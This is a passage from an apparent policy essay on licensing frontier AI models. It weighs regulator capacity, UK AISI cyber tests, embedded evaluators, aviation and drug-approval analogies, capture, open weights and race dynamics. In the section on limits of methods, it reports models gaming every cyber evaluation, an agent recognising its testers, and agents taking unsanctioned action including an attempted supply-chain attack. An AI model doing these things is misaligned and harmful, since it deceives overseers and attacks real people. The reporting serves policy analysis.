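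Even so, computing is probably the easiest of these shortages to fix. IFP's $84 million budget sets aside less than $6 million for it. Staffing the work that follows a test is harder. Somebody has to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved the problem properly, kept guessing until something worked, or failed because the question was wrong.

### The institutional case against licensing

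Even a well-funded agency might be unable to do the job that a licensing law gives it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, argue this in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They compare four ways of regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they ask whether anyone could comply with it and whether the government could enforce it.

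Licensing requires the most expertise, since officials must write the criteria, judge the applications, watch for violations and decide when to revoke a licence. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire, train and keep enough people for this, or that it should put them all in one agency. Agencies that oversee medicine or transport already understand their own fields, and a single AI regulator would either duplicate that knowledge or lack it.

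They also ask what an official would test. A car crash test imitates common accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will use it for. Developers also update models frequently, so someone would have to decide which changes require a new application.

The US government already licenses one kind of AI. The Food and Drug Administration approved its first medical device that uses AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. The agency has also begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original application, so that they do not have to reapply for each one. Guha and colleagues consider this experience useful but think it may not transfer, because a medical device, unlike a frontier model, has a narrow purpose.

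Their last institutional worry is that even a licensing rule meant for a handful of models could overwhelm the people who run it. Training methods are public and getting cheaper, so the number of models above any fixed level of ability will probably grow, and frequent renewals would add to the workload.

Some of these objections are weaker against the licences that most people now propose, though the doubts about updates and staff remain. The design in *Certified Safe* concentrates on severe dangers, so a regulator would not have the impossible job of certifying that a model is safe and useful for every purpose. An official can test whether a model will break into a network without knowing how hospitals or schools will use it. The number of models to review also depends on the threshold for requiring a licence. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months in the spring, a rate of about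 24 a year, which is far fewer than the AI medical devices that the FDA approves.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. They advise governments to improve their understanding of the risks before they regulate, and worry that legislators now depend on the knowledge of a few self-interested companies. The UK has more or less followed this advice by building an institute that tests models but cannot block their release.

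### What the UK institute found in its hardest test

That institute provides the best evidence that a government can do the technical work. The Last Ones, the simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, had 32 steps. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The designers had planted a weak route in the network for models to find.

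AISI then spent five months on the harder network, which it called Zero Energy. It built the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The designers planted no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness they had missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the test.

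| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier networks.

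Besides the disabled safeguards, the attack was easier than a real one because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The setup error is the most awkward of the three for a regulator because it was a mistake, while the other two were choices. A developer that had lost its licence over this result would have appealed on that ground, and the authority might have had to rerun the test.

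The test still let a government body check a leading laboratory's claim about its most dangerous model. AISI designed the test itself and used about $2,000 worth of model time. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

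AISI ran the tests from 10 to 13 November on a pre-release version of OpenAI's model and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A licensing authority with the same staff could therefore have had the evidence in time to decide whether to allow the release. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release the model, so AISI had no such decision to make.

Governments should find it easiest to judge a frontier model's abilities in cybersecurity. A simulated attack either succeeds or fails, and testers can repeat it cheaply without hurting anyone, whereas they can't test a biological weapon this way. The UK also already had an agency with many experts in computer networks.

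### Where the methods run out

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Now that a model can solve it every time, the network can measure improvement in later models only by how quickly or cheaply they solve it. If tests take five months to build and last for one generation of models, an authority will need to start building the next test before it has used the current one.

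Irregular, a private company, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's progress but a different one about its limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in four grades of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, called Elite, so the tests could still measure a stronger model. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Human experts may therefore misjudge which tasks are difficult for a model, which is a problem for any licence that depends on passing a test of a certain grade.

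Models also sometimes cheat on tests. In July AISI reported that this happened in every one of its cyber evaluations, with models exploiting the test to get a result instead of doing the task. Models may also identify who is testing them, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than it will later. In an experiment published in April, an AI agent inside one of AISI's closed test systems identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators, despite precautions.

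AISI has also had an accident. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took what it called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. It disclosed the incident and tightened its security. AISI is probably the most experienced government tester in the world, and a new licensing office would run the same kind of test with less practice.

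AEI goes further, arguing that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate the models' failures, a government programme can hardly certify that a model is safe, and its certificate would offer at most "a false sense of security". This is right about a certificate that claims to cover everything. But it is much easier to prove by testing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. After 12 successes in 12 runs, AISI could be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Northfield would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that Heron's safeguards met their limit.

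Current science therefore supports a power to block models better than it supports a licence, because officials can often find good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a licence requires evidence that it is not. An authority that still wants to issue licences should probably certify only that competent people spent a stated amount of effort looking for particular dangers and did not find them.

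### Must the examiner know as much as the developer?

Checking a claim usually takes less knowledge than producing the thing it describes. AISI could not have trained GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could build a network and test whether the model could break in. The government's dispute with Anthropic in June was partly over a claim that could be checked. A small team at CAISI could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with eight other models within days. Rasser describes a scramble, with only 24 hours between Amazon's reported discovery and the Commerce Department's letter. Officials at that point may have lacked time and a procedure more than knowledge.

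An examiner can easily check a company's claim that its model is dangerous, and the company has limited reason to exaggerate, although a frightening reputation can be good publicity. A claim that the model is safe is harder to check, because the examiner has to look for dangerous abilities that may appear only with skilful prompting, special tools or a lot of computing. An examiner who is worse at finding these abilities than criminals and foreign intelligence services will approve models that those groups can later misuse. Examiners therefore need to be at least as good as the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they do not need to match the developer's skill at building models.

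Outside tests cannot uncover some facts about a model's development. If the company does not disclose that it saw strange behaviour halfway through training, or that it dropped a test after a bad result, an examiner may not know to investigate. Finding such omissions requires someone inside the company who knows enough to notice what is missing.

### Borrowing other people's experts

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill that gap. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR evaluators publish but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

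OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, a request to delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning that arrives after the release is of little use.

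Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Amodei wants legislation that would require embedded evaluators, and writes that the White House accord of September encouraged similar steps across the industry. A law could also require evaluators to report serious dangers to the licensing authority immediately, whatever they have agreed about publication. But it could not quickly increase the number of qualified evaluators. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

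Licensed private auditors would also reduce the number of experts a government needs. A firm like Irregular can pay market salaries and test models for several clients, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on such firms to assess the largest developers. The government would still need some experts of its own, because an official who cannot judge a model may also be unable to tell a careful auditor from a careless one. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the authority should at least repeat a sample of the tests itself.

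The US government has in-house expertise at the National Security Agency, which already sets the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA employs many people who break into networks professionally, and it can use classified knowledge about real attacks in its tests. But it has no special knowledge of biology, and IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA may also want to use some of the abilities it is judging. Its secrecy makes it a poor choice for the final decision, since developers can't easily challenge tests they aren't allowed to see.

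### How delegation worked in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration has long faced the same shortage of experts, and it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing selects employees to carry out inspections and approve designs on the agency's behalf. In the years before the 737 MAX entered service, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of these employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, after first describing it to the FAA.

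The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were acting for the FAA.

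The House transportation committee went further in its investigation, published in September 2020, and accused Boeing of concealing important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those representatives.

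These findings complicate the comparison with aviation behind *Certified Safe*'s design. Its figure of two deaths since 2010 covers only American commercial aviation, so it leaves out both crashes. Those involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, but the FAA had certified the aircraft. Flying is still extremely safe, and delegation probably contributed to that, because the FAA could never have checked every part of every aircraft itself. Delegation failed when the agency no longer knew enough to notice which part needed its attention.

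A frontier laboratory changes its models much faster than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an authority that delegated testing would often run into the MCAS problem. It would need to be told about every significant change made after its first review. It would also need to keep enough experts of its own to choose the riskiest parts and test them directly.

### What user fees bought for drug reviewers

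The Food and Drug Administration charged its applicants instead. By the early 1990s it had too few reviewers, and companies and patients were complaining about the wait. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from companies that applied to sell new drugs, on the understanding that it would hire several hundred more reviewers and meet deadlines for its decisions.

Review times fell from a median of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite, to 10.1 months for a standard application in 2018. The fees grew from an average of $66 million a year in the mid-1990s to $820 million two decades later, according to Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim's *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020). By then, they paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

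Not all of the speed came from having more reviewers. Darrow and colleagues also found that at least two major trials supported 81% of new drugs approved between 1995 and 1997, but only 53% of those approved between 2015 and 2017. The agency often decided on less evidence, sometimes because Congress had asked it to speed up drugs for serious diseases. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to later need a serious safety warning or leave the market. Reviewers who are running out of time seem to make worse decisions, which is a reason to be careful with any rule that releases a model automatically when its review is late.

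Fees could pay for an AI licensing authority. If 24 models a year needed a licence, a charge of $3.5 million for each would cover the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI. A company applying to sell a new drug in the United States already pays more than $4 million. The largest AI developers could easily afford such a fee, although a small company might need a discount. But the agency would then depend on the industry for its income, which raises the danger of regulatory capture.

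When the FDA hired new drug reviewers in the 1990s, it could find people who already knew how to tell whether a drug worked, because researchers had been running controlled clinical trials for decades. Even with the same income, an AI authority would have to pay many of its new staff to invent tests for AI models.

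## What harm could licensing do at home?

Even a well-staffed licensing authority could do harm. A licence makes entering the market more expensive and works poorly for open-weight models. It also gives officials power over companies they dislike and delays useful products while reviewers work. A country would face these problems even if it had no foreign rival.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whoever built it. Suppose a licence application costs $20 million in experiments, staff and legal work. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The application would take 0.03% of a year's revenue at Anthropic, but half at a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million.

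This is why critics say licensing amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry or its biggest firms use regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's five principles on the day they appeared. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that such rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for their own use.

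Sacks also objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he says is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In an October post, he had warned that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

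The best reply is that regulators can combine a compute threshold with other thresholds. Anthropic's June framework, for example, exempts any developer below both its revenue and its spending thresholds. Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, found it "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though WIRED countered that a handful might, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. The framework would cover a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research, but such a company could afford the $20 million application, which would equal 2% of that spending.

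Sacks's factor of 100 also looks too high, since by Jared Kaplan's account some frontier Claude models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. But his warning about what would happen "eventually" is fair for any law that relies on compute alone, because computing gets cheaper and more firms would cross a fixed threshold each year. A test based on spending doesn't have this problem, so a legislature can meet most of Sacks's objection by licensing only models that meet both the compute and spending tests.

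But the exemption makes the law less protective. The start-up that distilled Heron would need no licence, although its model was dangerous in tests. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise. No threshold can exempt every small firm and still cover every dangerous model. A government could ease this conflict by paying for a short test of small developers' most capable models, which would move the fixed cost to taxpayers.

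The custom models are easier to deal with. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that a firm adapting someone else's model often lacks the expertise and inside information to test it properly. A law could therefore put most of the duty on the original developer and require the adapting firm to apply for a license only after a change that adds dangerous abilities.

Kahn answers Sacks by comparing AI with other regulated trades. San Francisco has strict rules for restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, so regulation and competition can coexist. But a restaurant permit costs far less than a frontier model's safety tests. Drug approval is a closer case. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper on the costs of drug regulation, reports that significantly more manufacturers entered the market and consumer prices fell after the US government lowered the barriers to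 making generic drugs in 2017. Approval costs had evidently been keeping competitors out.

A licensing authority might also come to prefer a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on having few enough firms for officials to watch. If so, officials would have little reason to regret driving small developers away.

### Capture by weak rules

Large firms can also use their influence to make rules too light. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require the rest of the industry to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

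Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who have also invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and notes that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it.

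Amodei has since asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators, which answers part of this criticism. But Anthropic's own draft bill gave critics new grounds for suspicion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after the bill leaked in October, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

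Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules would burden its rivals too heavily, while Karpf thinks they would demand too little of Anthropic. Both could be right, since a requirement that costs one company nothing may cost another a great deal. If Anthropic would gain from a rule, the rule deserves close examination, but it isn't necessarily bad. Paying evaluators from public funds, and making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, would address much of the problem Karpf raises.

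Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system as a way to discipline AI companies. Liability would spare start-ups the fixed cost of an application, but firms with few assets would have the least reason to be careful.

### Open-weight models

Drug approval works partly because the regulator can later change a label, order further trials or take the drug off the market. But companies often fail to carry out the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

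The authority has almost none of these powers over published weights. Users can retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and the authority will see few of the results. It can learn little about other altered versions from a report of harm from one. Drugs also reach most patients through doctors and pharmacists, who need licences of their own, whereas anyone with the hardware can run an open model.

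An authority would therefore have to judge an open-weight model as if somebody had already removed its safeguards. Heron might pass as a hosted service because its filters block dangerous requests, but fail as an open model because users could remove those filters. Under the same safety standard, the authority would refuse open weights at a level of ability where it still approved hosted models. This would hurt universities, security researchers and small companies that need a model they can inspect, alter and run themselves.

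In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the best-known case against licensing on these grounds. They argued that criminals can ignore a licensing law, so a government would have to monitor the data centres where developers train models, and do so more intrusively as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for two months. They thought licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

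They also argued that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the technology. Thousands of products built on the same model would share its security flaws. If many employers used the same model to screen applicants, a person rejected by one employer might be rejected by all of them.

A licensing law that nobody can enforce would do little to protect incumbents from competition, so the two halves of this argument are consistent only if honest developers obey the law and drop out while dishonest ones carry on. That could happen, but even then, fewer skilled teams would publish dangerous models.

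The attacks of autumn 2026, which relied partly on cheap open models, support critics of licensing on models behind the frontier. Their forecast has been less accurate at the frontier itself. Falcon cost under $1 million, but a developer now needs billions of dollars to compete with the leaders, so a government would have only a few companies to watch there. Much of the concentration of power that critics feared has also happened without licensing, and Amodei says that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power. A delay of a few years can still be useful if defenders use the time.

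Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against testing it for a particular ability, such as breaking into a network.

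Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. A regulator could license the hosted version first and let the developer publish the weights later, perhaps after a year without serious trouble. Or it could refuse publication only if the model added a dangerous ability that people could not already download. Most open models would pass the second test because they follow the frontier. The test would block the rare open release that led the frontier, and refusing any other kind would not achieve much.

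### The power to refuse as a political weapon

A frontier release can be worth billions of dollars, so an official who can refuse it can ask for a great deal in return for approving it. Delaying an application for three months may hurt the developer as much as refusing it, and a delay produces no decision that a court could review.

The Center for American Progress gives examples of what could happen under the unpublished White House framework. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election, but leave out the Democratic National Committee. The president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested, release its own. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model may say. The think tank finds such demands easy to imagine because Trump has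 already issued an order against "woke AI".

These examples are hypothetical, but a federal judge ruled in August that officials had already punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon. Castro observes that this dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He adds that even a narrow system of prior approval, the review of books written by former national security officials, has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

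Each proposed safeguard addresses a different abuse. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the blocking power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would then have no legal basis for demands about a chatbot's political opinions. Published criteria and written reasons would make it harder to treat two similar models differently. Disclosing who gets early access would expose a favour to one political party before the election. A deadline would prevent an official from quietly leaving an application undecided.

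The Center for American Progress also wants access to the courts and a possible override by Congress, whichever legal power the president uses. Covering every legal power matters because the export-control letter of June 2026 relied on one that Congress had not written for AI releases.

Judicial review would probably protect developers less than it seems to. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company has good reason to avoid antagonizing its regulator, because its profits depend on getting more products approved. This helps the regulator get careful testing, but it also discourages the company from suing, since the official it takes to court may decide its next application. In June a customer challenged the letter in court, while Anthropic negotiated. A licensing statute could account for developers' reluctance to sue by letting customers and competitors sue as well.

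The case for a statute is that not having one did not protect anyone in the summer of 2026, when the government controlled two companies' releases with no criteria or deadline. A law with good safeguards would make abuse harder than it was then. But if the safeguards were missing, the law would make such control routine, which is worse than an occasional improvised order.

### Why an official prefers to say no

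An official who approves a dangerous product can expect to be blamed for it. Journalists can interview the victims, and Congress can hold hearings. But people who would have benefited from a product the official held back usually don't find out.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Officials are also rewarded for holding drugs back. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide eventually if news of the birth defects had not arrived during the review. On that account, the delay saved American children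 because doctors elsewhere discovered the harm in the meantime, and a delay in which nobody learns anything would not have this benefit.

Sacks expects "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The cost of a queue depends on how much better the new model is than the one people already have. Suppose that Heron would bring its users $20 billion of benefits in a year, and that Northfield's previous model already gives them 80% of that. A 60-day review then costs them about $660 million, compared with $3.3 billion if they had no model to use in the meantime. The review is worth the $660 million if it cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster by at least 0.13 percentage points.

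When probabilities are this uncertain, the official's fear of blame will influence the decision. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have decades of statistics on it. An AI reviewer can always imagine a catastrophe that no test has ruled out. Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining a horrific result does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

The bias may still be weaker in AI than in medicine. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested against the FDA's slowness, and the agency sped up its reviews of drugs for serious diseases. Those patients were unusual in knowing which drugs they were waiting for. AI developers always know which of their models are awaiting approval, and they have lobbyists and direct access to the president. An AI authority might therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA ever did.

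### What happened to new drugs after 1962

Most of the evidence on over-caution starts with the 1962 drug amendments, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. They required companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the effect. He first estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. Before the law, developing a drug took about two years, and the size of the market two years earlier predicted the number of new drugs quite well. A model based on that relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16, compared with 42 from 1951 to 1962.

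Peltzman then found that the benefits lost from the missing drugs were much larger than the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to consumers equaled a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. It also reported his finding that the proportion of ineffective drugs had not fallen.

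Policymakers gave the study what a 1977 essay published by the Cato Institute called an "exceedingly chilly reception". Some of the objections were good. A count of new drugs treats a major advance and a minor variation as equal, and FDA officials maintained that the number of important new medicines had stayed fairly steady. The timing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because research was becoming less productive in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. Something other than American law therefore explains much of the fall, but the difference between the two countries still suggests that the law made research substantially less productive.

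Later evidence supports this. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The regulator moved quickly because everyone could see the harm a delay would cause.

The comparison applies only partly to AI. Peltzman studied the effects of a law that made companies prove their products worked, which most proposals for frontier AI would not require. Northfield would have to show that Heron does not create certain severe dangers, but not that it writes good software. Peltzman's main calculation also compares lost medicines with wasted money, while an AI licence is supposed to prevent disasters that harm people who never used the product. Both differences make licensing look better for AI than Peltzman's figures suggest.

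The cost of producing evidence does carry over from drugs to AI. By 1976 developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article from the Cato Institute. Carpenter and Ezell also say that the main cost of an approval system is the experiments that come before the decision. A deadline for the regulator's decision would not limit those experiments, and an AI regulator could add new requirements for years without missing a deadline.

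### What happened to reactors

Nuclear power is a harsher example. At the end of 2016, NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify its design. The commission did so in January 2023. NuScale said that the application had cost more than $500 million and taken two million hours of work. By then the company wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another approval and did not get it until May 2025. Before that approval, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their planned plant because its costs had risen and too few utilities had signed up.

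Licensing explains only some of the delays and cost overruns at American reactors. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, just under four years after the application. They were the first it had approved for construction since 1978. The builders finished them in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. It attributed only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules.

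A review as slow as NuScale's would amount to a ban on frontier models. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a six-year wait is a tenth of its working life, while a frontier model may stay at the frontier for only a few months. The five to nine years that Castro cites for safety reviews of new aircraft would have the same effect. But these figures come from agencies that examine physical designs in great detail, and the AI proposals of 2026 involve reviews of 30 to 90 days. NuScale's second application is a more useful warning, because the company's product changed while officials were still studying the old one, and AI developers change their products far more often.

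Nuclear licensing also shows what can happen when a regulator has to consider the dangers of a technology but not the dangers of doing without it. A utility that cannot build a reactor may burn coal or gas instead, and the pollution kills people whom a nuclear safety regulator has no duty to count. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The following year President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

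An AI authority could make the same mistake if its statute mentioned only catastrophes. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, and the June order against Anthropic cut off some of those defenders. Legislators could require that whenever the authority refuses a model or delays it for long, it publish an estimate of what users are losing. Officials would then have to answer for the models they held back as well as those they approved.

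## When would licensing cost a country its lead over a rival?

Licensing may also let a rival state catch up. This worry reportedly led Trump to call off the signing ceremony in May. It came up again in September, when Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's response, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump.

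The objection has four premises:

1. Licensing slows the country that adopts it.
2. The rival does not slow down.
3. A country that loses its lead suffers grave military or political harm.
4. That harm is greater than the harm that licensing would prevent.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing believe that whoever controls AGI first could dominate the world. An opponent of licensing need only think that falling behind would be dangerous and that licensing makes falling behind more likely.

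### How much lead would a delay cost?

Suppose the United States finishes each generation of models six months before China finishes an equal one, and each generation takes either country six months to build. Without a licensing requirement, American models are ready in months 0, 6 and 12, and their Chinese equivalents in months 6, 12 and 18.

Suppose first that a licence delays each model's release by one month but does not slow development. The American model finished in month 0 goes on sale in month 1, and China's equivalent still arrives in month 6, so the lead in released models falls from six months to five. It stays at five because the next American model is still finished in month 6 and goes on sale in month 7. The lead in finished models remains six months.

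This assumes that the review doesn't take researchers away from their work, and that the developer can build its next model without the sales or user data from the last one. A developer that needed those sales to pay for its next data centre would start building later, so part of the delay would carry over to the next model.

The result is very different if each generation must wait before it helps to build the next, as under Amodei's proposed speed limit. With a one-month wait, American models are ready in months 0, 7, 14 and so on. The lead shrinks by a month with each generation and is gone after six generations, or three and a half years. With a wait of two and a half months, American models are ready in months 0, 8.5, 17 and 25.5. China catches up in month 18, while the third American model is still waiting, and finishes the following generation first.

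| Generations delayed | Release delayed by 1 month | 1-month wait before building the next | 2.5-month wait before building the next | Release delayed by 1 month, rival copies released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | −9 | 6 |

The table gives the lead in months, and a negative number means the rival is ahead. The two middle columns show the lead in finished models, and the outer two show the lead in released models.

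The middle columns show what happens if all progress stops during the wait. If work continued at half speed using older models, each wait of two and a half months would set the country back 1.25 months, and its lead would last until the fifth wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would use up a six-month lead only after about 13 generations, even if all research stopped during each wait.

They also assume that both countries work equally fast. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. China would then need more than 11 months for a generation that takes the United States six. An American laboratory could wait two and a half months with each generation and still extend its lead. But an advantage that large should make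 the lead grow rapidly, and Parrack describes the lead in research as only a few months. Either the estimate is too high or something is helping China keep up.

Copying is one likely explanation, and it would mean that delaying an American model also delays its Chinese equivalent. Suppose that China can match an American model only by studying the released version, which takes six months. If a licence moves the American release from month 0 to month 1, the Chinese equivalent moves from month 6 to month 7. The lead in released models stays at six months, and the lead in finished models grows to seven because the American model is still finished at month 0. If only half of China's progress depended on copying, the Chinese model would be delayed by half a month, and the lead in released models would fall to five and a half months.

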